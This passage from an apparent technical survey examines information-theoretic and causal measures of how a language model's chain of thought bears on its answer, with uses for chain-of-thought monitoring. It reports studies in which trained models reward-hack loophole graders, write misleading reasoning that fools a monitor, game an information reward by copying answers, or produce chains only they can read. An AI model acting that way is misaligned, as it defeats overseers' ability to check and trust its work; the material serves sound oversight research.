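The estimate of the information errs in the opposite direction and can be far too high. If the 200 rollouts begin with 200 different tokens, each token appears with exactly one answer, so the full model gives that answer a probability of 1. The estimate then equals the entire uncertainty about the answer, as if the first token determined the answer, even if the tokens are pure noise.

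The approximation still fails if we drop the tokens that never occur, because the theorem assumes a fixed table that gradually fills up, and the list of observed tokens keeps growing as rollouts accumulate. A common rule of thumb is to have about five expected observations in every cell. With 200,000 cells, that takes at least a million rollouts, and far more in practice because some tokens are much rarer than others. Two tokens together have 2.5 billion possible values, and a whole chain of thought will probably never occur twice.

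### Remedies and what each one loses

Coding the text by hand, as in the example, is the simplest remedy. A person or a second language model reads each chain of thought and records a few features, such as the method used or whether the text mentions a hint. The coder shouldn't know the answer, so the analyst should first remove any sentence that states it.

A label can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so the coded test gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y|X), sampling error aside. A result of zero applies only to the label tested. If the answer depended on whether the model tried dividing by 17, for example, a label for the general method might not record it. Trying labels until one works also risks false positives. Twenty irrelevant labels, each tested at the 5% level, will produce one on average, so it is better to choose the label on one batch of rollouts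 and test it on another.

With embeddings, the analyst does not have to choose which features of the text to measure. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The analyst can cluster the embeddings and use each text's cluster as its label. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, do this with 10 clusters to find repetitive steps in mathematical solutions. A single solution gives them too few samples, and separately generated solutions may not match step for step. So they have a language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the steps in place.

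That procedure suits their purpose but would be wrong for a Granger-style test. The variants come from whichever model did the rewriting, so they aren't rollouts of the model under study, and every sample has a different prompt. Clustering the embeddings of ordinary rollouts avoids both problems. With 10 clusters and a yes/no answer, the test would have 9 degrees of freedom, which 200 rollouts can support.

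The number of clusters still affects the result. For one problem, the information that Halder and colleagues attribute to the reasoning totals 1.27 with 10 clusters and 1.74 with 20. Some of the increase may be real detail, but some may be chance, because 20 clusters for each of three variables make a table with 8,000 cells. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can lose information and that the estimates may depend on the choice of encoder. Barnett and Bossomaier criticize crude binning of continuous data more strongly, warning that the estimates may not even approach the true value steadily. Nobody knows in advance what the clusters mean, either, so they might separate chains by length or tone and miss the difference in method.

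Held-out prediction can use the whole chain of thought. The analyst trains two predictors on some of the rollouts, one with the chain of thought as input and one without it, then compares the log probabilities they assign to the answers in the remaining rollouts. Chance patterns in the training rollouts don't help predict the answers in new ones, so the huge number of possible texts no longer guarantees a perfect fit.

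Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, developed most of what this requires. They fine-tuned a second language model to predict the correct answer from the reasoning up to a given step, and measured how much each new step reduced its error. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the sum 42%. The three steps raised the predictor's log probability of the correct answer by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively. The small gain at the third step correctly showed where Llama was failing.

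A Granger-style test would instead need to predict the answer the model gave. If a model reasons its way to the right answer and then states a wrong one, its reasoning predicts the correct answer well but the stated answer poorly. The method also depends on how good the predictor is. A weak predictor will miss information, and estimates can fall below zero, which true conditional mutual information never does. Ton and colleagues report an average of −0.011 for steps that human labellers had marked as neutral. They also list the computation needed to train the predictor as a limitation. Splitting the data leaves fewer rollouts for the test, and the chi-squared threshold no longer applies because the two models are evaluated on rollouts they weren't fitted to.

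A permutation test can assess the significance of any of these statistics. The analyst keeps the chains of thought in place, shuffles the answers among rollouts of the same prompt and recalculates the statistic. Shuffling breaks any link between a chain and its answer but preserves how often each answer occurs. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. This method doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. In the 391 example, a shuffle would match the real table about once in 70,000 tries, while the chi-squared formula gives once in 150,000, but the difference has no practical importance.

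Permutation controls the test's false-positive rate, but it doesn't improve a poor description of the text. If all 200 rollouts begin with different tokens, a predictor that uses the first token can fit every shuffle as perfectly as the real data, so the test avoids a false positive but could never detect a real effect. Permutation can also be slow, especially if the analyst has to retrain a predictor after each shuffle. Wollstadt and colleagues needed many shuffled data sets for their brain recordings, and calculated that analyzing 15 people in one experimental condition would take 8,200 hours. Running the analysis in parallel on a graphics card was about 50 times faster.

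For a first study, results would be easiest to defend if the label were chosen in advance and tested by permutation. Held-out prediction makes more sense when nobody knows which part of the text matters.

### Pooling rollouts from several prompts

A result from one prompt may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on others, so analysts usually want to combine prompts. Adding the tables together brings back the confounding that a fixed prompt removed. Suppose another model gets the question about 391 and the same question about 397, which is prime, 100 times each. For 391 it uses method A in 80% of rollouts and answers yes in 80%, and for 397 both figures are 20%. The method makes no difference to the answer on either prompt. But in the combined table, 68% of the method A rollouts end in a yes, against 32% of the method B rollouts, and the statistic is 26.5, higher than in the example with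 a real link.

To prevent this, both models need a separate yes rate for each prompt, and shuffles must stay within a prompt. The statistics and degrees of freedom then add up across prompts. Fifty prompts with two labels and two answers have 50 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 67.5. A significant total means a link exists on at least one prompt, but it might come entirely from a handful of them.

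Rollouts of the same prompt resemble each other more than rollouts of different prompts, so they can't be treated as independent samples when making a claim about prompts in general. Suppose an analyst samples 40 rollouts on each of 50 prompts, or 2,000 in total, to estimate how much the chain of thought raises the log probability of the answer on average. If this gain has a correlation of 0.1 between rollouts of the same prompt, the standard correction for clustering divides the sample size by 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. The average is then only as precise as one from about 408 independent rollouts. Without the correction, the reported margins of error will be less than half as wide as they should be.

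The usual solution is to calculate one value per prompt and find the margin of error by resampling whole prompts. Prompts from the same template should also be resampled together, because fifty versions of a word problem with different numbers, like those of Halder and colleagues, are closer to one independent problem than to fifty.

For a fixed budget, using more prompts with fewer rollouts each makes a general claim more precise but the estimates more biased. With 40 rollouts and one degree of freedom, a prompt with no link gives an average estimate of 1/80, or 0.0125 nats. Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce this bias, since it is upward on every prompt. Subtracting the average estimate obtained on shuffled data removes most of it.

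### Building a running answer

An experimenter can restore the missing answer history by asking the model for its final answer after each step of the chain of thought. The experimenter copies the text so far, adds the request to the copy and records the reply. The original chain then continues without the request. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* uses the term "early answering" for the basic operation of cutting a chain of thought short and asking, "Final answer?"

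Asking the model for its answer before the first step and after each step produces a series, Y_0, Y_1, Y_2 and so on. Each reply can be a single answer or a set of probabilities over possible answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's probability distribution over answers after each partial chain of thought and tracks how its entropy changes from step to step. The paper shows that entropy can fall without progress toward the correct answer, because a model can become more certain of a wrong one.

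With a running answer, the transfer entropy at step t has its history back:

T_t = I(Z_t; Y_t | Y_{t−1}, X)

Here Z_t is the step the model has just written, which counts as part of the past because it comes before the answer Y_t. Suppose the model finds at step 3 that 391 = 17 × 23, its running answer changes from no to yes, and step 4 repeats the factorization. Step 4 would look like a good predictor of the final yes in the single-answer design, but it adds nothing when the test uses the running answer, which was already yes after step 3. With a two-valued label and a yes/no answer, the test at each step has 2 degrees of freedom.

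The series is still non-stationary, so the analyst should follow Wollstadt and colleagues and pool across rollouts at the same point in the reasoning. Finding that point is harder than in a laboratory, where the clock can start when a stimulus appears, because step 3 may be a calculation in one rollout and a restatement of the question in another. The analyst could line the rollouts up by an event, such as the first attempted division, but would then have to leave out rollouts without it. Steps pooled from the same rollout also form a cluster.

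Another option is to let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an early answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a sentence in the chain of thought with alternatives the model generates, keeps those with a different meaning and continues each one to the end, which gives a distribution of final answers. This takes far more compute. For 200 rollouts of 20 steps, early answering requires 4,000 short queries, one after each step, while running 50 continuations from every step requires 200,000 continuations.

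An analyst can't recover running answers from stored transcripts, because the model stops after step 3 and states an answer only when the experimenter cuts the text there and inserts a request. Collecting the series therefore already involves an intervention, even though the test treats the replies as ordinary observations. Someone with enough access to do this could usually also rewrite step 3 and see directly whether the answer changes.

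## Measuring predictive information with the model's own probabilities

A language model provides the full predictor that a Granger-style test needs, because it samples its answer from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the chain of thought. An experimenter can feed the same text back in and read off p(y|x,z), the probability of answer y after prompt x and chain of thought z. If the answer is several tokens long, its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it.

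The experimenter therefore doesn't have to label chains, cluster them or train a predictor. This approach also satisfies a strict assumption of the chi-squared theorem, that the full model is correct, because the rollouts are sampled from these probabilities. But the experimenter has to score the answers with the same weights and sampling settings that produced them, and needs access to the probabilities, which sellers of commercial models often withhold. Answers with the same meaning, such as "Yes" and "Yes, it can", are also different strings with separate probabilities, so the measure works best when answers have a fixed format.

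The reduced predictor, p(y|x), takes more work. It is the probability of the answer averaged over every chain of thought the model might have written:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Nobody can list every possible chain, but an experimenter can average over a sample.

### Scoring each answer against a group of chains

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, do this with groups of 16 rollouts of the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of K, their estimate is

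Î_i = ln p(y_i|x,z_i) − ln [ (1/K) Σ_k p(y_i|x,z_k) ]

The first term is the log probability of the answer after its own chain of thought. The second is the log of the same answer's average probability across all chains in the group. Scoring every answer after every chain in a group of 16 takes 256 probabilities, but the model doesn't have to write any new text.

In the example about whether 391 has a divisor, suppose the probability of a yes is 0.8 after any chain that uses method A and 0.5 after any chain that uses method B. A group contains eight chains of each kind, so the average probability of a yes is 0.65.

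| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Probability after its own chain | Average over the group | Estimate, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, yes | 40% | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.208 |
| Method A, no | 10% | 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.560 |
| Method B, yes | 25% | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.262 |
| Method B, no | 25% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.357 |

A single estimate can be negative, which means the answer was less likely after its own chain than after a typical one. The weighted average is 0.051 nats, the same as the estimate from counting 200 rollouts. With real chains, the probabilities would also vary within each method, and the estimator would include that variation, which is lost when using only the two labels.

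Each answer's own chain is one of the 16, so the average in the second term is at least a sixteenth of the probability in the first. This limits every estimate to at most ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. The limit doesn't matter for a question with four options, because the information can't be more than ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But a programming task can have thousands of plausible answers. If 1,000 were equally likely and each chain determined one of them, the true information would be 6.9 nats, but the estimate would be at most 2.77.

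The estimate is also slightly low on average, even when the true value is far from the limit. If half of all chains make the answer certain to be yes and the other half make it certain to be no, the true information is 0.693 nats, but the average estimate from groups of 16 is 0.661. Estimates made by counting patterns in a table are instead too high on average.

### What the information is worth to a monitor

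Anwar and colleagues wanted to know when reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. Let A be a property of the answer, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. One ideal monitor sees only the prompt, and another sees both the prompt and the chain of thought. The second monitor's accuracy minus the first's is the uplift, δ. Anwar and colleagues prove that, with information in nats,

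0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(A;Z|X))

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Reading a chain changes the ideal monitor's probabilities for A, and the gain in accuracy can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the probabilities after and before reading. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and its average over chains is I(A;Z|X).

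Since A depends only on the prompt and the answer, the predictive information splits in two:

I(Y;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|A,X)

If the predictive information is zero, both terms on the right are zero and the monitor gains nothing from the chain. Positive information is therefore necessary for uplift, but not sufficient, because all of it could be in the last term. For example, a chain that discusses only what to name the variables could help predict the code without revealing whether it cheats.

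Even information about A may not improve accuracy. In the 391 example, knowing the method provided 0.051 nats of information but didn't make a yes-or-no guess more accurate. High accuracy can also require a lot of information. For a property that is true half the time, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

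Real monitors do worse than ideal ones for two reasons. A monitor may misread what the chain implies about the answer (the information gap), or it may fail to judge the property even if it has the answer (elicitation error). Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in their text. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of the model, such as whether it classifies the prompt as a likely test, because A must be a property of the answer.

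### Training a model to write informative chains

The same estimate can serve as a reward in training. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to train small open Qwen2.5 models on three tasks with loopholes. In MBPP, a set of Python exercises, the code had to pass two tests the model could see. A third, hidden test checked whether the model had hard-coded the expected outputs. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass.

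One version of the training rewarded only the task score. A second added a reward for convincing a monitor that the model wasn't cheating, and a third added the information estimate to both rewards.

| Task | Reward | Information estimate, in nats | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
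| MBPP | Task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| BigMath | Task only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 0.6% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1.4% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 94% | 1.3% | 19% |
| Lean4 | Task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98% | 0.6% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |

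On BigMath and Lean4, the chains became misleading even without a reward for fooling the monitor. The model wrote what looked like a real solution, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Rewarding the model for fooling the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating and restored most of the monitor's accuracy, but much less of it on Lean4. On MBPP, the 71% success rate was close to the 78% the model reached when the grader used all three tests.

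The estimate was a less reliable guide to what a monitor could detect. The MBPP model trained on the task alone had almost no predictive information, yet the monitor was right 92% of the time. One of its chains contained an explicit plan to hard-code the results, but the model cheated so often that always guessing that it cheated would have been about as accurate. Anwar and colleagues write that predictive information fell further under monitor pressure on all three tasks, but their final figures show this only for BigMath. On Lean4 the estimate rose slightly while monitor accuracy fell from 16% to under 1%.

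True conditional mutual information can't be negative, so the negative BigMath figures also need explaining. If the scoring probabilities are exactly those that generated the answers, the expected estimate is an average of KL divergences, which can't be negative either. However, Anwar and colleagues divide each estimate by the answer's length to avoid rewarding long outputs. This gives short answers extra weight and can make the average negative. A mismatch between the probabilities used for sampling and for scoring could do the same. Dividing by length also helps explain why all the figures are small.

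A model might earn the information reward by copying its answer into the chain. This answer leakage can inflate any predictive measure. To encourage it, Anwar and colleagues told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the average estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. When the prompt instead described the estimator and how to exploit it, the share was 26.0% and the average estimate was 0.058. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of rollouts in either case. Anwar and colleagues consider the differences in the estimate unimportant, although 0.064 is about a quarter higher than 0.051. Copying doesn't raise the estimate when every rollout gives the same answer, because the other chains predict that answer just as well.

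Text that only the model can interpret is harder to deal with. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved simple equations and earned a reward if the monitor expected its answer to be wrong. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its chains and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, results varied across five training runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved almost every equation in clear steps. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, for example by writing mistakes that it ignored when it gave the answer. In the last, it did very badly at the task and wrote chains that the monitor couldn't follow, but the information estimate was by far the highest of the five. The estimator counts any information the model can extract from its own text, even if no one else can read it.

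### Information that a particular reader can use

Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with a different model, such as the monitor. Text that this model can't decode would then add nothing to the measure. Earlier research on written explanations, or rationales, also used separate models. In 2020 Peter Hase and colleagues trained one to predict another model's answers, and measured how much more accurate it was when given the rationale. The following year Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed a version in which the model predicts the correct answer instead.

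Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, objected that such tests can reward a rationale for merely restating the answer. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, for example, a model might answer "refrigerator" and explain, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." To measure what a rationale adds to an empty restatement like this, which they call B, Chen and colleagues used conditional V-information:

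I_V(Z→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|Z,B)

Here Z is the rationale, Y is the answer, and V is a family of predictors, such as all the versions of one language model that fine-tuning could produce. H_V is the lowest average of −log p(y) that any predictor in V can achieve, so the measure includes only information that predictors in V can use. If V contained every possible function, the measure would equal ordinary conditional mutual information.

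Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5 Large, an older language model, one on the restatement alone and the other on the restatement plus the rationale. On a set of commonsense questions, empty restatements scored high on both older measures but low on *REV*. *RORA* (2024), a later method for evaluating rationales, uses the same information measure.

The baseline restatement already contains the answer, so a rationale could add nothing for a perfect predictor. *REV* can give a positive score only because its predictor is imperfect. It also measures how well a rationale supports an answer for T5, which may have little to do with how the original model reached that answer.

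### Two versions of "without the reasoning"

The choice of baseline also matters when the probabilities come from the model under study. So far the reduced model has been p(y|x), the average over the model's own chains. The other natural choice is p₀(y|x), the model's answer probabilities with no chain, which an experimenter gets by telling the model to answer immediately or by supplying an empty chain.

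The averaged baseline keeps reasoning in place but removes the knowledge of which chain the model wrote, while the no-chain baseline removes the reasoning itself. Comparing the model's probabilities after each chain with the no-chain baseline gives the average divergence

E_z Σ_y p(y|x,z) log [ p(y|x,z) / p₀(y|x) ]

where E_z is the average over chains. To relate this to predictive information, multiply and divide inside the logarithm by p(y|x), then split it:

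E_z Σ_y p(y|x,z) log [ p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) ] + E_z Σ_y p(y|x,z) log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

The first term is the predictive information, I(Z;Y|X=x). The logarithm in the second doesn't depend on the chain, so averaging over chains simply turns p(y|x,z) into p(y|x), and the term becomes the divergence between the two baselines:

average divergence from the no-chain baseline = I(Z;Y|X=x) + D( p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x) )

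Suppose every chain leads to the right answer, but the model is right only one time in four when it answers directly. The averaged baseline gives the right answer a probability of 1, so knowing the particular chain adds nothing and the predictive information is 0. The no-chain baseline gives the right answer a probability of ¼, so the divergence from this baseline is log₂(1/¼), or 2 bits. The table compares this with three other cases.

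| Case | Predictive information, in bits | Divergence between the baselines | Average divergence from the no-chain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chain leads to the right answer, and direct answers are right one time in four | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each chain settles on one of four equally common answers, and direct answers are spread evenly over all four | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The 391 example, if direct answers are yes half the time | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
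| The hint-following model, if it also follows the hint when answering directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the no-chain comparison gives the same result for opposite reasons. In the first, reasoning raises accuracy from 25% to 100%, but every chain leads to the same answer. In the second, the chains determine each answer but leave the overall mix of answers unchanged. The first case shows that a chain can be necessary and still carry no predictive information, so a low value of I(Z;Y|X) is not evidence that the model could do without reasoning.

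The no-chain comparison has two weaknesses. Telling the model to answer at once changes the prompt, and a model trained to reason at length may behave strangely when it can't, so some of the divergence could come from the unfamiliar situation. The divergence also has no upper limit, whereas predictive information cannot exceed the entropy of the answer. If direct answering gives the right answer only once in a thousand tries, the divergence for the first case in the table is about 10 bits. Jia and colleagues instead keep the chain and mask the model's attention to it, which is an intervention inside the network.

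A study should report both parts of the identity, because the total can be the same for a model that always benefits from reasoning and one whose reasoning leads it to a different answer each time.

### Dependence that the written logic explains

Neither baseline shows which parts of the chain matter. In a sound argument, the answer should depend mostly on the steps that support it. Liu and colleagues measure how far this is true by comparing the argument's structure with the model's probabilities.

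The model first solves a problem in numbered steps. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then reads the solution and picks out, for each step and for the answer, a set of earlier steps that is just enough to derive it. If S is the set that supports the answer and R is the rest of the chain, the predictive information splits into a part that the stated logic explains and a part that it doesn't:

I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;S|X) + I(Y;R|X,S)

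Liu and colleagues split each intermediate step's dependence on earlier steps in the same way. Their unfaithfulness score is the unexplained dependence divided by the total dependence. They calculate it either for the answer alone or for the whole response.

The answer's score depends on its probabilities after the full chain, after only the supporting steps and after no steps. In an invented example, a chain contains the factorization 391 = 17 × 23 and a remark that many odd numbers are prime. Only the factorization supports the answer. The probability of "yes" is 0.95 after the full chain, 0.90 after the factorization alone and 0.50 after neither step. The unexplained part is the divergence between the first two distributions, 0.017 nats. The explained part is the divergence between the last two, 0.368 nats. The answer's unfaithfulness is the unexplained part divided by the sum of both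 parts, 0.017 / 0.385, or about 4%.

The probability without a step should be an average over everything the model might have written in that step. Liu and colleagues approximate this by deleting the step, so their baseline is the no-chain kind. They also generated the solutions by always choosing the most probable token, which gives only one chain and one answer per prompt. Predictive information across such rollouts would be zero, but deleting steps can still change the probabilities. Their scores therefore measure sensitivity to missing text rather than estimate I(Z;Y|X).

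#### Testing the scores with secret notes

To validate the scores, Liu and colleagues added notes to the prompt and told the model not to reveal them. In one test, the note said that an expert had endorsed the model's original answer. This should mainly affect the final answer. In another, the note contained an outline taken from the original solution, which should affect the reasoning as a whole. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

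| Problems | Unfaithfulness of | No note | Note with the answer | Note with an outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

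As predicted, the note with the answer raised the answer's score but not the whole response's, and the outline raised the whole response's score, though by a large amount only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A third note said that the original answer was wrong, and Liu and colleagues looked at the cases where the model then changed its answer. Both scores rose on all three datasets, but the changes on MATH were well within the margin of error.

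The results are weaker evidence of hidden dependence than they may seem. If the note remains in the prompt during scoring, all three probabilities are conditioned on it, so neither part includes its direct effect on the answer. The note could still raise the score by making the answer likely from the start. The supporting steps would then add less information, and the unexplained part would be a larger share of the total even if it hadn't grown. Reporting the two parts separately for each note would help show whether it had.

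The scores also depend on how the model lays out its work. When the model was not required to number its steps, the answer's unfaithfulness on MATH was 9.2% with no note and 18.5% with the answer note. The choice of model for extracting the logic mattered less, since two alternatives to DeepSeek largely agreed with it on which steps supported which and gave similar scores.

#### Uncertainty, accuracy and training

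Answers with higher unfaithfulness scores also tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations between score and entropy ranging from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and problem sets. This could be partly arithmetic, because an answer that is almost certain with or without the other steps leaves little unexplained dependence to measure. The whole-response score had no clear relationship with uncertainty, and neither score consistently predicted whether the answer was correct.

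A second measure is the share of the dependence that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. On MATH, an instruction to avoid irrelevant work cut this share from 36% to 18%. When the researchers removed these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and problem set. The model may use one irrelevant step to write the next without needing either for the answer.

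Liu and colleagues also tried to train a model to be more faithful. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, rewarding it for making each step predictable from its supporting steps. On MATH, the whole-response score was 19.7%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.3% before any training. When they also removed irrelevant steps from the training solutions, the score fell to 18.3%. They acknowledge that the improvement in faithfulness is modest.

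### Step entropy

A cheaper measure uses only the probabilities the model calculates while writing. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, define the entropy of a reasoning step as the sum of the model's uncertainty about each of its tokens. They prove that this limits how much the step can reveal about the answer to someone who has read all the others:

I(Z_j; Y | X, all other steps) ≤ H(Z_j | X, earlier steps)

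Step j, written Z_j, can't provide more information than the uncertainty about its content, and reading the later steps as well can't increase that uncertainty. A step with low entropy therefore provides little information, but a step with high entropy may also provide little, because the model could have phrased it in many ways.

To shorten chains of thought, Li and colleagues replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a skip marker and asked the model to answer from what remained. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from 91.4% to 91.1%, with 27% fewer tokens. The token reduction was much smaller than 80% because low-entropy steps tended to be short. DeepSeek-R1-14B fell from 65.5% to 58.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but this is a difference of only two answers out of about 30. In a trial on 50 problems, removing the highest-entropy steps reduced accuracy immediately.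 Once more than 40% of them were removed, the model did worse than with no reasoning at all.

The entropy of a step is a sum over its tokens, so long steps tend to score higher than short ones. Li and colleagues propose correcting for this by dividing the entropy by the number of tokens. The proof doesn't cover this version, because a long step can have a low average and still contain a lot of information. The original limit can also mislead. Once the text has set up the multiplication of 17 by 23, the result may be so predictable that the step stating it has almost no entropy, but an answer that depends on the product still requires the model to read it from the text or recalculate it.

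## When a predictive link is also a causal one

The measures so far all describe prediction. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish how much knowing the source helps to predict the target from how much changing the source would alter the target. These two quantities can be far apart in most sciences, but they can be exactly the same for a language model because engineers know how each token leads to the next.

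### Forcing a chain the model could have written

An ordinary transformer carries only the text from one token to the next. The software also stores intermediate results, but the weights and the tokens so far completely determine them. Chance enters only when the software samples a token, and it affects the rest of the rollout only through that token. If an experimenter copies a chain of thought from one rollout and pastes it after the same prompt in a new one, the model is in the same state as when it wrote the chain, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it gives the same probabilities for the answer.

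The causal graph leads to the same conclusion. Its arrows run from X to Z, from X to Y and from Z to Y, so the probability of a whole rollout has one factor for each variable:

p(x,z,y) = p(x) p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

An intervention on the chain removes the factor that normally produces it, p(z|x), and leaves the other two alone:

p(x,y|do(z)) = p(x) p(y|x,z)

Forcing the chain can't change the prompt, which came first, so the prompt still has probability p(x). Dividing both sides by p(x) gives

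p(y|x,do(z)) = p(y|x,z)

Measuring the left side takes an experiment, while an analyst can estimate the right side from observation. In the 391 example, the model answers yes 80% of the time after a chain that uses method A. If an experimenter pastes such a chain after the question in 1,000 new rollouts, about 800 will end in yes.

This derivation would fail if something outside the graph affected both the chain and the answer. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) studies systems in which each variable depends on earlier variables and on its own random disturbance, which is independent of everything before it. In such a system, setting all of a variable's direct causes to particular values has the same result as observing those values. For a language model, the direct causes of the answer are the prompt and the chain, and the disturbances are the random numbers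 the software uses to draw tokens.

The random numbers also make a set of rollouts resemble a clinical trial. A trial assigns the drug at random, so a patient's health can't influence who gets it. Rollouts from the same prompt likewise get their chains at random, and they don't differ in any other way before the answer.

Observing and forcing can also differ if the output influences later inputs. *Directed Information* (2026), a technical survey, shows that the average KL divergence between the observed and forced distributions equals the directed information from the output back to the input. A final answer comes after the whole chain and can't influence it, so the divergence is zero. The divergence is also zero for running answers if the experimenter asks for them on a copy of the text, since an answer left in the original could influence later steps.

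### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed a measure of causal influence that uses forced probabilities in place of observed ones. They introduce it by comparing it to adding dye to a river and looking for the colour downstream, which works because the dye wasn't in the water before. The information flow from the chain to the answer, with the prompt held fixed, is

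I(Z→Y|do(X)) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_z p(z|do(x)) Σ_y p(y|do(x),do(z)) log [ p(y|do(x),do(z)) / Σ_z′ p(z′|do(x)) p(y|do(x),do(z′)) ]

The logarithm compares an answer's probability after one forced chain with its average probability over all the chains an experimenter might force. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the measure as the mutual information between source and target when an experimenter fixes the background and picks the source's value at random, here with probabilities p(z|do(x)).

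For a language model, each forced probability in the formula has an observed equivalent. Nothing else in the graph causes the prompt, so p(z|do(x)) = p(z|x), and Raginsky's result gives p(y|do(x),do(z)) = p(y|x,z). The denominator becomes Σ p(z′|x) p(y|x,z′), which is p(y|x), the averaged baseline that Anwar and colleagues estimate from groups of rollouts. The rest is the formula for conditional mutual information:

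I(Z→Y|do(X)) = I(Z;Y|X)

The 0.051 nats in the 391 example therefore measure causal influence as well as prediction. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves a similar equality for the graph it uses to explain classifiers.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises two objections to information flow. Forcing values disturbs the system, so it's unclear how well the measure describes the undisturbed system, and the flows from separate causes needn't obey a chain rule. Neither is a problem here. If an experimenter pastes in each reasoning chain as often as the model would write it, the distribution of answers doesn't change. Conditional mutual information also obeys a chain rule, so an analyst can divide the total among the reasoning steps.

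### What other fields can't rule out

Economists and neuroscientists can write down the same equations, but they have trouble justifying the causal graph. In the weather example, an analyst with no record of the air masses could not have discovered from the temperatures that Albany had no effect on Boston. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) assumes that no hidden variable influences more than one of the observed ones. This is a strong assumption for an economy, where central banks and investors react to news that no data set includes, or for a brain, where electrodes record a tiny fraction of the cells.

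Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that every causal conclusion requires at least one causal assumption, and that observational data can't test such assumptions. This is also true for language models, but their assumptions come from how the software works. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can check that the weights stay fixed, that the random draws are independent and that the model receives no text besides the recorded prompt and chain. Customers of a commercial service usually can't, and have to rely on the provider's description.

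### Where the argument stops

A rollout may depend on text that the analyst doesn't have, such as the developer's hidden instructions, earlier messages or documents the model has looked up. Any missing text that affects both the chain and the answer is a confounder. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) gives the basic case, in which observing one effect of a common cause changes the probabilities for the other effect, but forcing the first effect to occur does not change them.

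The hint-following model behaves this way if the log omits the colleague's remark. Raginsky measures the gap between observing the chain and forcing it as the average divergence between the two resulting distributions of the answer. For this model the gap is 0.19 bits, which is all the mutual information between the chain and the answer. For the chain-following model the gap is zero, even when the log omits the remark.

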